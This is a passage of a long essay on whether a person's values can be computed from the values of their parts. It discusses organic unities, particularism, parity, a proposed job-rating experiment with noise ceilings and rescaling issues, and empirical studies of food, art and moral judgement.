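|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Virtue is separable here, but happiness isn't. On Moore's reading, happiness has the same value in both rows, and its combination with virtue or vice accounts for the rest. On the conditional reading, happiness is worth 2 in a virtuous person and −2 in a vicious one. The two readings give the same four totals, so we can't choose between them by judging whole situations. They differ on whether a vicious person's happiness contains anything good that the vice outweighs.

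The choice between the two readings doesn't affect predictions about the value of wholes. The conditional reading seems to save additivity, but only by listing a separate value for happiness under each condition, which is one of the ways to make the claim empty.

### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels did this in 1975 to criticise the view that active euthanasia, which involves killing the patient, is worse than passive euthanasia, which involves letting the patient die. He described two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One goes through with it. The other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. We can set out the argument as follows:

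1. The two men act equally badly.
2. The cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
3. If a factor makes no difference in one such pair of cases, it makes no difference in any.
4. Therefore, active euthanasia is no worse than passive euthanasia.

According to Brown, Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that arguments of this kind covertly assume that value is additive. The third premise would hold if each factor added a fixed amount to the badness of an act, but factors might combine in some other way.

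For example, suppose an act is exactly as bad as its worst feature. Let killing have a badness of 20 and letting die 5, and let a malicious motive have a badness of 100 and a merciful motive 0. (These numbers and this rule are only an illustration.)

| | Kills | Lets die |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious motive | 100 | 100 |
| Merciful motive | 20 | 5 |

Someone with these values agrees with Rachels that the two men are equally bad, because their malice is worse than anything else about what they do. The same person can think, without contradiction, that active euthanasia is worse than passive euthanasia by 15. The rule is simple and covers all four cases, but it violates the third premise.

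Rachels's argument needs only separability, which is weaker than additivity. If killing versus letting die were a separable component, a tie in one setting would be a tie in all of them. Additivity matters when someone uses a pair of cases to measure *how much* a factor counts. If the malicious killer had a badness of 101 instead of 100, killing would be worse than letting die in both rows. Separability would hold, but the difference would be 1 in the first row and 15 in the second.

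Kagan's objection removes one reason to think that killing is no worse than letting die, but it doesn't show that the importance of the distinction varies. That would require showing both that the two men are equally bad and that active euthanasia is worse than passive. A defender of additivity could reject either judgement. Perhaps both men are so wicked that people fail to notice a small difference between them. Intuitions about one pair of cases are weak evidence on this, and psychologists have since measured such interactions in moral judgement directly.

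### Reasons that change direction

Dancy is the best-known defender of *moral particularism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes its boldest form as the claim that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version says that there may be some principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on them. Dancy argues from holism about reasons, which the dissertation *Particularism and Holism* defines as the view that a consideration that favours an act in one situation can count against it in another.

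Pleasure is a plausible example. If a present would give someone pleasure, that is a reason to give it. If a crowd would take pleasure in a public humiliation, the pleasure seems to make the humiliation worse. A particularist could then argue:

1. The pleasure an act gives is a reason for it in some cases.
2. In other cases, the pleasure an act gives is a reason against it.
3. Therefore, what pleasure contributes depends on the other features of the case.
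4. Therefore, no principle covers what pleasure contributes in every case.

If the premises are true, pleasure is not separable, so no additive rule with pleasure as a component can be right. The case of happiness and vice follows the same pattern.

The last step is much stronger, and it doesn't follow. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism gives particularism no support. (*A Matter of Principle* (Schroeder 2007) reviews their *Principled Ethics* together with Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles*.) A principle can state when a consideration switches from counting for an act to counting against it. For example, pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering, in which case it counts against the act. Ross had already put similar conditions on pleasure, which he thought prima facie good only if it was neither undeserved nor the expression of a bad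 disposition.

The particularist therefore needs another premise, that the exceptions are too numerous and varied to write down. Dancy believes something like this, since he denies that anyone could codify how the features of a case give rise to reasons or how those reasons combine into a verdict. But examples of reasons changing direction can't establish the premise, because each adds only one exception to the list.

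Suppose an act may have or lack each of twenty features. If each feature's contribution depends on two of the others, it can take four values, so 80 scores cover all twenty features. If it depends on all nineteen others, a single feature may need 524,288 scores. Holism is true in both cases, but only the second threatens the idea that a short rule determines the value of the whole.

Dancy also distinguishes reasons from features that affect them. An *enabler* allows something else to be a reason without being a reason itself, and an *intensifier* makes a reason stronger. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is a reason to return it to them, but perhaps not if they stole it from a library. The lender's ownership of the book is then an enabler, and the fact that it is their only copy could be an intensifier. One could write this as a rule that starts with a score for having borrowed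 the book, multiplies it by 1 if the lender owns the book and by 0 otherwise, and doubles it if the lender has no other copy. Multiplicative utility functions contain similar interactions.

An opponent could say instead that the real reason is "I borrowed this from its owner", and that this always counts in favour of returning the book. Dancy would object that this confuses what favours the act with the conditions needed for anything to favour it. The disagreement matters for explaining why one should return the book, but it matters less for whether value is compositional, because both descriptions lead to the same verdicts and need about the same amount of information.

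Some reasons may count in the same direction in every case. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weak particularism on which only some considerations change direction. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that the suffering an act causes to a non-rational being always counts against the act. He also argues that the reasons in Dancy's examples aren't ultimate. Having borrowed a book may matter only because of something more basic, such as respect for other people's property, which might always count in the same direction.

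### Redescribing the parts

Crisp's reply suggests that whenever a part seems to change its value, one can look for a better description of the part under which its value stays fixed. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that one can always work out how good a thing is by adding up the values of its features, starting from the features that someone values for their own sake.

Oddie applied this strategy to the Kantian example. He replaced happiness with *just deserts*, which people get if they are virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. An additive rule then fits the table, with a score of 4 for virtue and 2 for just deserts:

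- virtuous and happy: 4 + 2 = 6
- virtuous and unhappy: 4 + 0 = 4
- vicious and unhappy: 0 + 2 = 2
- vicious and happy: 0 + 0 = 0

There are independent grounds for this redescription. Ross, for example, counted happiness in proportion to virtue as a distinct good, not reducible to virtue, knowledge or pleasure. We can also test the redescription by adding knowledge as a third component, which gives eight cases instead of four. We could estimate the score for just deserts from the four cases with ignorant people and use it to predict the values of the four with knowledgeable people. If the predictions failed, that would be evidence against the redescription.

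This treatment fails for some patterns. Suppose virtue and happiness together are worth 3 and every other case is worth 0. Brown shows that there are only three ways to divide the four cases using two independent yes-or-no features: virtue and happiness, virtue and just deserts, or happiness and just deserts. None of them gives an additive rule, because under each, a case with only one of the valuable case's two features is worth the same as a case with neither. Each feature therefore adds nothing, and an additive rule would have to give the valuable case 0 as well.

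Brown, however, thinks it is arbitrary to insist on independent features. If any proposition can be a part, one can always restore additivity. His smallest parts are propositions that each rule out exactly one case. In this example, the proposition that the person is not both virtuous and happy gets a score of −2, and the three propositions that rule out the other cases get 1 each. If the person is virtuous and happy, only those three propositions are true, and the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In any other case, the first proposition and two of the others are true, and the total is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. Brown proves that scores like these exist for any finite set of cases, whatever their values.

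This method needs four scores for four cases, and each score depends on all four values, so someone who knew three of the values could not use it to work out the fourth. With twenty yes-or-no features, it would need more than a million scores. Additivity would be true of everyone's values but would not help anyone predict a judgement they had not already collected.

Brown accepts that additivity is insignificant when the parts are propositions, but argues that it matters when the parts could exist by themselves. For example, one could cut a painting in half and hang the halves separately. If the painting is good because its halves contrast, the contrast isn't in either half, and the value of the whole may well exceed the sum of the halves' values.

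Redescription is therefore a good reply to a counterexample only if there are far fewer new parts than cases, and if scores learned from some cases predict others. "I borrowed this from its owner" meets this test quite well, since it applies equally to bicycles and money. If we then had to add "and the owner hasn't gone mad, and there isn't a war on, and the book isn't evidence in a trial", each addition would cover fewer new cases, until we were just listing a verdict for each case.

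### Options that no single scale can rank

All the rules so far give a number as the value of the whole, and any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. One of her examples is a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. The *small-improvement argument* runs as follows:

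1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. If they were equally good, accounting with slightly higher pay would be better than skydiving.
3. Accounting with slightly higher pay is not better than skydiving.
4. Therefore, the careers are not equally good.

Chang argues that the careers can still be compared. Mozart and Michelangelo illustrate her *chaining argument*. Mozart is clearly a better artist than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. If a small improvement can't turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, then Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Chang calls the relation between them *parity*.

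Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument works like the ancient paradox of the heap. In that paradox, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so even a single grain should be a heap. Chang had anticipated the objection and argued that "is comparable with" isn't vague in the way "heap" is, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

The small-improvement argument alone rules out a single scale, so it is a problem for composition rules however that dispute is resolved. Its weak point is the claim that neither career is better. Perhaps one is better and the person can't tell which, or perhaps "better" has no sharp boundary in such cases. Chang rejects the second explanation, which appeals to vagueness. A person's hesitation is compatible with all of these accounts, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

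If the argument succeeds, it applies to all three strengths of compositionality, since each assumes that the value of a whole is a number. It also contradicts the first condition of the theorem on additive utility, that the person can compare any two wholes. But the value of a whole could still follow from its parts in another way. Suppose accounting scores 8 for security and 2 for excitement, while skydiving scores 2 and 8. Security should get between one third and two thirds of the weight, but nothing settles the exact weight. We then count one career as better than another only if it has the higher weighted score at every weight in that range.

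| | Security has one third of the weight | Security has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 4 | 6 |
| Skydiving | 6 | 4 |
| Accounting with higher pay (security 8.3) | 4.1 | 6.2 |

Neither career is better, even with the extra pay for accounting. But accounting with the extra pay is better than accounting without it at every weight. Two scores for each career and a range of weights determine all of these comparisons, so the ranking is compositional even though it is incomplete.

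If each career instead had an interval of value, and counted as better than another only when its whole interval lay above the other's, some better jobs would not count as better. For example, if accounting had the interval 4 to 6 and accounting with higher pay had 4.1 to 6.2, the better-paid job would not count as better, because the intervals overlap. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang offers a mathematical proof that intervals of value are incompatible with parity.

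A rule with a range of weights sometimes leaves two options unranked, which may accurately describe the person's values. Fixing the weight of security at one half would instead make the careers tie at 5 each, and a small pay rise would then make accounting the better choice.

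## What experiment could show that someone's values are compositional?

If someone's values are compositional, their judgements of simple situations should predict their judgements of more complicated ones. A fairly small experiment could test this on one person.

### Predicting new combinations

Suppose the person is rating job offers. Each job may or may not have high pay, short hours, interesting work, friendly colleagues and working from home. Five yes-or-no features make 32 possible jobs, of which 16 have at most two of the features and 16 have three or more. The experiment would run as follows:

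1. The person rates the 16 jobs with at most two features, in random order.
2. The experimenter fits several rival rules to these ratings and records what each rule predicts for the other 16 jobs.
3. The person rates the other 16 jobs.
4. Some days later, the person rates all 32 jobs again.

An additive rule has a starting value and a score for each of the five features, and the experimenter chooses these six numbers to minimize the squared errors. A pairwise rule also has an interaction for each of the ten pairs of features, for 16 numbers in total. The third method is a baseline without any rule for combining features. It copies the rating of the most similar job already rated, or the average of their ratings if several are equally similar.

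The pairwise rule has as many adjustable numbers as there are ratings in the first step, so it will fit those ratings perfectly whatever they are. Only its predictions for the other jobs can count as evidence.

For example, suppose high pay and interesting work are worth 3 each to someone, and the other three features 2 each, except that friendly colleagues add nothing when the person works from home. If the ratings contain no noise, the predictions are:

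| Job | Actual value | Additive | Pairwise | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pay, short hours, interesting work | 8 | 8.3 | 8 | 5.3 |
| High pay, friendly colleagues, working from home | 5 | 6.3 | 5 | 4 |
| All five features | 10 | 11.4 | 10 | 4.6 |

Copying does badly partly because it can never predict a rating higher than the ones it copies from. A fairer comparison would also have the person rate 24 jobs chosen at random and use the rules to predict the ratings of the remaining eight. Nearly every one of those eight would then differ from a rated job in only one feature.

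Noise in real ratings harms the pairwise rule most. To predict the value of the job with all five features, the rule adds the ratings of the ten two-feature jobs, subtracts three times the ratings of the five one-feature jobs, and adds six times the rating of the job with no features. If each rating is typically off by half a point, the prediction is typically off by nearly five points, even for someone whose values follow the pairwise rule exactly. Noise would put the additive rule's prediction off by only about 0.7. The additive rule can therefore predict better simply because it is less sensitive to noise. Averaging several ratings of each simple job would help, as would focusing on jobs with three features, where the pairwise rule multiplies the error by 2.6 instead of 9.5.

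### The noise ceiling

No rule can predict someone's ratings perfectly if the person would rate the same job differently next week. The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy this inconsistency allows, and we can estimate it using the second round of ratings.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of inconsistency in 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 choices, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their own usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when several features favoured each patient. So a rule that predicts 80% of someone's choices on a hard pair may be as accurate as any rule can be.

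Using the agreement between a person's repeated answers as the ceiling sets it too low. Suppose someone choosing between two options gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers then agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a rule that always predicts the usual answer is right 80% of the time. If ratings scatter around the person's average by one point, two ratings of the same job typically differ by 1.4 points, while a perfect rule would typically miss by one.

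The ceiling can also be too high, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left to make this less likely. Waiting longer between sessions would also help, but people's values may change in the meantime. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, the models' predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, and some people seemed to use fewer features over time. The sample may also be unusually consistent, since only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions.

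### Reading the results

| Result on the 16 new jobs | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The additive rule reaches the ceiling | The values are additive, at least on this rating scale |
| The pairwise rule reaches the ceiling and the additive rule doesn't | The values are compositional, with interactions |
| Neither rule reaches the ceiling | The values follow some other rule, or none |
| The ceiling is barely above guessing | No conclusion |

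To test separability, the experimenter compares each job that has a feature with the same job without it, which gives 16 comparisons per feature. If working from home improves some jobs and makes others worse, by more than noise can explain, the feature is not separable.

To test substitution, the experimenter would need a component with more than two levels, including two that the person values almost equally, such as two kinds of colleague. The experimenter would then check whether swapping one for the other ever makes much difference.

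If both rules fail, that is weak evidence against compositionality, because the person's values may follow a very short rule that neither fitted rule can express. For example, someone might be content with any job that has at least one good feature, and rate every such job 1 and a job with none 0. The pairwise rule would predict 0 for a job with three good features and −5 for the job with all five, while copying would get every rating right. The experimenter could suggest the "at least one good feature" rule after seeing the results, but would then have to test it on new judgements.

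Success would also be more impressive with ten features, when the pairwise rule would use 56 numbers to describe 1,024 jobs.

### Interactions that depend on the rating scale

Suppose someone rates a job 1 if it has neither high pay nor short hours, 2 if it has only one of them, and 4 if it has both. An additive model predicts 3 for the job with both, so there seems to be an interaction of 1. But the base-2 logarithms of the ratings are 0, 1 and 2, so on that scale each feature adds 1 and there is no interaction. The interaction in the original ratings may come from how the person uses numbers rather than how they value jobs.

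Loftus (1978) explained the problem in *On interpretation of interactions* with an imaginary memory experiment. The chance of recalling something falls between 5 and 20 seconds, and it falls further in one condition than in the other. Whether people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of recalling it. Loftus drew four curves that this relation could follow. On two of them forgetting is faster in the condition with the larger drop, on the third it is equally fast in both, and on the fourth it is slower.

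An interaction is *removable* if it disappears under some rescaling that keeps the ratings in the same order. A reversal of ranking is not removable, because if someone prefers quiet to noise when alone and noise to quiet in company, no such rescaling can make quiet better in both settings.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and classed only four as clear reversals. Many of the others were borderline cases, in which a factor has an effect in one setting and apparently none in the other. The friendly colleagues who add nothing to a job done from home fit this pattern. No rescaling can remove this interaction, because it would have to turn a difference of zero into a positive one. But if the colleagues add even 0.01 to a job at home, rescaling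 could remove it. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that it is zero, especially near the top or bottom of a scale.

A bounded scale is a particular problem for the held-out jobs, because they have the most good features. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists bounded scales as one situation where interactions can appear or disappear. If someone gives 9 out of 10 to a job with two good features, a third can add at most one point. Including some bad features, such as a long commute, would keep more ratings away from the top.

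The experimenter can also try an additive rule on rescaled ratings. Suppose each extra feature doubles someone's rating, so a job with none of the five features is rated 1 and a job with all five is rated 32. The pairwise rule, fitted to jobs with at most two features, predicts only 16 for the job with all five. An additive rule fitted to the logarithms of the same ratings correctly predicts 32. Jobs with three or more features can therefore help distinguish a curved rating scale from interactions between particular features. But rescaling gives the experimenter extra freedom to fit the data. Birnbaum (1982) questioned a procedure that rescaled the ratings separately for each repetition of an experiment and then calculated the statistics without accounting for that freedom. In the job experiment, the experimenter should choose the rescaling using the first 16 ratings and keep it fixed for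 the other 16.

If the claim is only that an additive rule ranks jobs correctly, a removable interaction doesn't count against it. The interaction matters if the claim is about the utilities that guide someone's choices under risk, and the experimenter can check for it by offering gambles like those over health and wealth.

### A test that needs only rankings

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1967) described the general problem of finding scales for the components and testing a composition rule at the same time, using only the ranking of the combinations. Double cancellation is one such test, and it needs two components with at least three levels each.

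Loftus illustrates it with hypothetical recall probabilities, which we can treat as one person's ratings of jobs out of 100:

| | Little holiday | Some holiday | Much holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pay | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Medium pay | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Low pay | 10 | 35 | 40 |

This person prefers high pay with some holiday (70) to medium pay with much holiday (65). If the values are additive, the step from medium to high pay must be worth more than the step from some to much holiday. The person also prefers medium pay with little holiday (45) to low pay with some holiday (35), so the step from low to medium pay must be worth more than the step from little to some holiday. Together, these imply that going from low to high pay is worth more than going from little to much holiday. The person should therefore prefer high pay with little holiday (50) to low pay with much holiday (40), and does.

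In symbols, with a score for each level, the two preferences are

high + some > medium + much

medium + little > low + some.

Adding these and cancelling "medium" and "some", which appear on both sides, gives

high + little > low + much.

An additive rule reproduces the ranking in this table. Scores of 0, 4 and 6 for pay and 0, 2 and 3 for holiday put all nine jobs in the right order, including the tie at 50.

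Now suppose low pay with much holiday scores 55 instead of 40. More pay is still better at every level of holiday, and more holiday is still better at every level of pay, so both components remain separable. But low pay with much holiday now scores higher than high pay with little holiday, which scores 50. Loftus concludes that no rescaling can remove this interaction.

The test makes no allowance for mistakes, though. If someone with additive values gives the wrong answer to each of the three comparisons 10% of the time, they will affirm the first two preferences and deny the third about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Larger tables contain many such tests, 16 with four levels of each component and 100 with five, so an experimenter should expect a few violations and repeat the comparisons that seem to violate the condition before concluding anything.

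### Averaging over people

Averaging ratings across people can hide interactions. Suppose two people both rate a job 0 if it has neither high pay nor short hours, and 2 if it has only one of them. If a job has both, the first person rates it 6 and the second rates it 2. The first person's ratings have an interaction of 2 and the second's have an interaction of −2, but their average ratings of 0, 2, 2 and 4 are additive.

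Averaging different people's ratings can also create interactions. Suppose one person gives 3 to any job with high pay and 1 to any other, and a second person does the same with short hours. Each cares about only one feature, so neither person's ratings show an interaction, with or without logarithms. Their average rating is 1 for a job with neither feature, 2 for a job with one, and 3 for a job with both. If the experimenter takes logarithms of these averages, an interaction appears, because without one the job with both features would have an average of 2 × 2 = 4. Taking logarithms of each person's ratings before averaging avoids this.

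Pooling choices can even remove the ranking altogether. Three people with additive values might rank the features as follows:

- pay, hours, interesting work
- hours, interesting work, pay
- interesting work, pay, hours.

Two of the three people prefer a well-paid job to one with short hours, two prefer short hours to interesting work, and two prefer interesting work to high pay. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's are consistent, so the experimenter should fit the rules to each person separately. Rating 32 jobs twice takes 64 judgements, about as many as in one session of the kidney experiment.

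### Choosing the components

People in the kidney experiment were told eight things about each patient, including their number of dependent children, how much they drank and how long they had been waiting, but not their age. Someone who thought age mattered in itself could only guess it from other features, such as the years of life a transplant would add. Any effect of that guess would look like an effect of the listed features.

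A missing component can also look like an interaction. Someone who reads about a highly paid job with short hours may suspect that it is illegal. Their low rating would suggest that pay and hours interact, although they may only be subtracting points for the suspected crime. Stating in every description that the work is legal would test this explanation. Interviewing people beforehand about what matters to them would help find components the experimenter hadn't thought of.

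The experimenter should settle the list of components before the person rates the last 16 jobs, because redescribing the components afterwards could make anyone's values look additive.

### When predictions stop improving

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong forum post, proposes a different test. It argues that human values have few *dimensions*, meaning that a small set of numbers captures most of what drives people's choices. If so, predictions of someone's choices should improve quickly as we collect more comparisons from them, then level off. For about ten dimensions, the post estimates that the improvement should slow at around 150 comparisons. The author says they are confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

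An experimenter would train a predictor on 25 comparisons, then 50, 100, 200 and so on, each time measuring its accuracy on comparisons it had not seen. The accuracy at which the predictor levels off matters as much as the number of comparisons it needs to get there, because an additive rule stops improving once it has good estimates of its scores, even if the person's values include many interactions it cannot represent. If accuracy levels off at 70% when the noise ceiling is 85%, the predictor is missing something. If it levels off at the ceiling after 150 comparisons, that number was enough for that predictor and that kind of question.

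Even then, the result wouldn't show that the values are compositional. Suppose everyone shares the same long, irregular list of verdicts and differs only in how much risk they will accept. A predictor with the list built in can estimate one person's attitude to risk from a few comparisons, so the curve levels off early even though no short rule generates the list. Conversely, someone's values could be additive, and so compositional, but have a thousand independent scores. Then 150 comparisons would be far too few to estimate them all.

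A commenter on the post makes a related objection to evidence from language models. Researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal activations can track how good or bad something is. The commenter suspects that models also have one or a few directions for "elephant", but sending an alien one number wouldn't explain what an elephant is. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already contains the concept.

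If the test comparisons resemble the training comparisons, a predictor can do well by copying similar cases, and its accuracy may level off without its having learned any rule. To test for composition, the experimenter would have to keep some combinations of features out of the training comparisons, however many comparisons there are.

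## What have studies of human choice and moral judgement found?

Studies of food, art and moral dilemmas have found that a weighted sum of features predicts people's judgements better than chance. But a weighted sum can beat chance and still miss most of what someone cares about, and few of these studies held back whole combinations of features for testing, as the job experiment does. Other experiments have found patterns that no weighted sum can produce.

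### Valuing new foods

Neuroscientists in London combined pairs of familiar foods into 13 new ones, such as tea jelly and beetroot custard. People in a brain scanner chose between the new foods without having tasted them, knowing they would have to eat one of the foods they chose.

The researchers wanted to know whether people imagine tea jelly by thinking of tea and of jelly. Brain cells respond less strongly to something if they have just responded to it. So if imagining tea jelly uses the cells that respond to tea, those cells should respond less to tea jelly just after someone has imagined tea than just after they have imagined avocado. In a group of 19 people, the researchers found this weaker response in both the medial prefrontal cortex (a region behind the forehead whose activity tracks how much people value things) and the hippocampus (a region involved in memory).

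The effect faded after the first of three scanning sessions. It was also weaker in another 19 people who had tasted each new food once, although this difference was not quite statistically significant in the medial prefrontal cortex. People may therefore work out the value of a new thing from its parts and then remember the result.

These foods were new combinations, but the researchers didn't test whether they could predict how much someone would like tea jelly from how much that person liked tea and jelly separately. The experiment suggests that people think of the parts, but it doesn't show how they combine them.

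*Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations* provides tentative evidence about the rule people use to combine values. When apes and people chose between new mixtures of tastes, the people often avoided the mixture with the ingredient they liked least, even when the two mixtures had similar values overall. They may have given extra weight to that ingredient, which an additive rule doesn't allow. But the samples were small, and the researchers couldn't measure how much each person disliked each ingredient. If some people found their least favourite ingredient especially unpleasant, an additive rule would predict the same choices.

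### Predicting bids from nutrients

Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty (2017), in *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, did try to predict the value of a whole from its parts. They asked 23 people in Los Angeles, who had not eaten for three hours, to bid between $0 and $3 for each of 56 foods, from cauliflower to Kit Kats. The participants then rated how much fat, carbohydrate, protein, vitamin, sugar and salt they thought each food contained. The researchers predicted each person's bid for each food from a weighted sum of that person's ratings, with the weights fitted to the same person's bids for the other 55 foods.

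The best of the 64 versions tested used fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.45 with the actual bids (reported as 0.481 on a transformed scale), so it explained about a fifth of the variation. It also correctly placed a food in the upper or lower half of a person's bids 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's beliefs about nutrients predicted their bids better than the true nutrient content did.

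A model can predict the bid for a new food without being able to predict the value of a new combination. When Suzuki and colleagues left out strawberry yogurt, the set still contained blueberry yogurt, plain yogurt and many other snacks, so copying the bid for the most similar food might have worked just as well. They also compared weighted sums only with other weighted sums, and they acknowledge that value might depend on some non-linear combination of nutrients.

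The unexplained four fifths could come from interactions, missing components or inconsistency. Some components were certainly missing, because *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* points out that people also care about brands, prices and packaging. People's values may also change while researchers measure them. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalysed 30 people's choices among 60 snacks and found that the value they placed on a snack shifted within a single session. Without an estimate of the noise ceiling, we can't tell how close the nutrient rule came to the best possible prediction.

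Brain scans from the same experiment fit the idea that people combine nutrients into an overall value. Activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, carried information about each of the four nutrients and the food's overall value. In the inner part, the researchers could detect only the overall value. The two parts became more strongly connected while people considered a food. These results suggest where the brain combines the nutrients, but not whether it adds them or combines them in some other way.

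Later work on monkeys gives better evidence that the weights are stable. *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities identify biological sources* describes experiments in which monkeys chose between different amounts of drinks with controlled fat and sugar content. Each monkey had its own trade-off between nutrients and quantity. The values estimated for fat and sugar predicted choices in other sessions and with other flavours, and a separate experiment with more varied drinks gave the same result. This is some evidence that nutrients are separable from flavour, at least for monkeys choosing drinks.

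### Predicting who will like a painting

Paintings are a harder test because their components are less obvious. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) had six people each rate 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3. Software measured simple visual features, such as the average hue and brightness of the whole image and of its segments. Thirteen people with experience in art rated four higher-level features: whether each painting was abstract or concrete, dynamic or still, hot or cold, and positive or negative in emotional tone.

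The value of a painting in their model is

v = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where each f is the amount of a feature in the painting and each w is the weight a person gives that feature. The weights differ between people but stay the same for every painting. The model predicted ratings of paintings that the researchers had left out when fitting it, and did so better than chance for all six people.

Iigaya and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict ratings directly from the images. The network could in principle learn interactions between features, so it should have been more accurate than the weighted sum if interactions mattered a lot, but the two were about equally accurate. This suggests that additive weights capture most of what can be predicted from those images, though the evidence is modest. The researchers note that the network might have improved with more training, and both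 models may have missed the same things.

The 2023 experiment replicated a 2021 study by much the same team, in which more than 1,500 people rated pictures online. In a stronger test, the 2021 study found that a program trained on ratings of art could also predict which photographs people would like, according to Whitney Clavin in Caltech's magazine. A program that had only memorised which kinds of painting people like would have predicted these poorly. However, *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* reports that how much a feature affects liking depends on the kind of item. Weights learned from paintings may therefore carry over to photographs but not to faces or snacks.

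Researchers disagree about how much people's tastes in art overlap. An early version of one study, *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (2020), suggested that much of the variation in visual preference is common to everyone. John O'Doherty, who worked on the study, later told Medical Xpress (2021) that parts of each person's taste remained unexplained and might depend on what a painting means to them or on their past experiences.

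Two other studies point in different directions:

- *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* predicted how appealing people would find moments in two films, using a model fitted to other viewers. It predicted ratings of the documentary *Home* well, but did less well with *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings.
- *Preserved Aesthetic Judgements in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) found that the identity of the viewer predicted liking better than any feature of the artwork did.

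The second finding is compatible with an additive rule. If one person gives every painting high marks and another gives every painting low marks, knowing who is judging helps a lot in predicting the mark, even if both weigh a painting's features in the same way.

### Adding or averaging

Under an additive rule, adding something good always improves the whole. The psychologist Norman Anderson argued that people often average instead, so adding something good helps only if it is better than the average of what is already there. In a 1965 experiment, he asked people how much they would like someone described by a short list of adjectives. They gave higher ratings to a person with two very favourable adjectives than to one with two very favourable and two mildly favourable adjectives.

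A plain average doesn't explain all of Anderson's results, because people gave even higher ratings to someone with four very favourable adjectives than to someone with two. He proposed that people begin with a neutral impression, which counts in the average too:

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …).

Here s₀ is the initial impression, the other s values are the scores of the adjectives, and the w values are their weights. Suppose all the weights are 1, the initial impression is 50, a very favourable adjective scores 90 and a mildly favourable one scores 60. (These scores are only an illustration.)

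| Adjectives | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| One mildly favourable | (50 + 60) / 2 | 55 |
| Two very favourable | (50 + 90 + 90) / 3 | 76.7 |
| Two very favourable, two mildly favourable | (50 + 90 + 90 + 60 + 60) / 5 | 70 |
| Four very favourable | (50 + 90 + 90 + 90 + 90) / 5 | 82 |

A single mildly favourable adjective raises the rating from 50 to 55, but adding two to a description that already has two excellent qualities lowers it from 76.7 to 70. Whether someone has the mild quality is therefore not a separable component. Yet the rule is short, and someone who knew the scores and weights could predict the rating of any list of adjectives.

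Averaging may also explain why weighted sums predict judgements of foods and paintings well. Every food has some level of fat and every painting some level of brightness, so the same features go into every judgement. If the weights also stay fixed, the denominator in Anderson's formula never changes, and averaging becomes a weighted sum. The two rules make different predictions only when some wholes have more parts than others.

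Solomon Asch, another psychologist, thought instead that when people form an impression of someone, the adjectives change each other's meaning, so that calmness in a kind person is a different quality from calmness in a cruel one. On this view, a mild compliment after two strong ones may make the strong ones seem less sincere. This resembles the dispute over whether a vicious person's happiness is itself less valuable or only makes a worse whole, and ratings of the wholes don't easily settle it.

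The same pattern appears with ordinary goods. Christopher Hsee reported in 1998 that people would pay about $33 for a set of 24 intact pieces of crockery. Other people would pay only about $23 for a set with the same 24 pieces and 16 more, nine of them broken. The larger set had seven extra usable pieces, and its owner could throw the broken ones away. When people saw both sets together, they would pay slightly more for the larger one. People seem to have judged a set by its average quality when they saw it alone, and by its number of usable pieces when they could compare the two.

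### Moral dilemmas

The largest collection of moral judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age and number, whether they were human, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the dilemmas' other features, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

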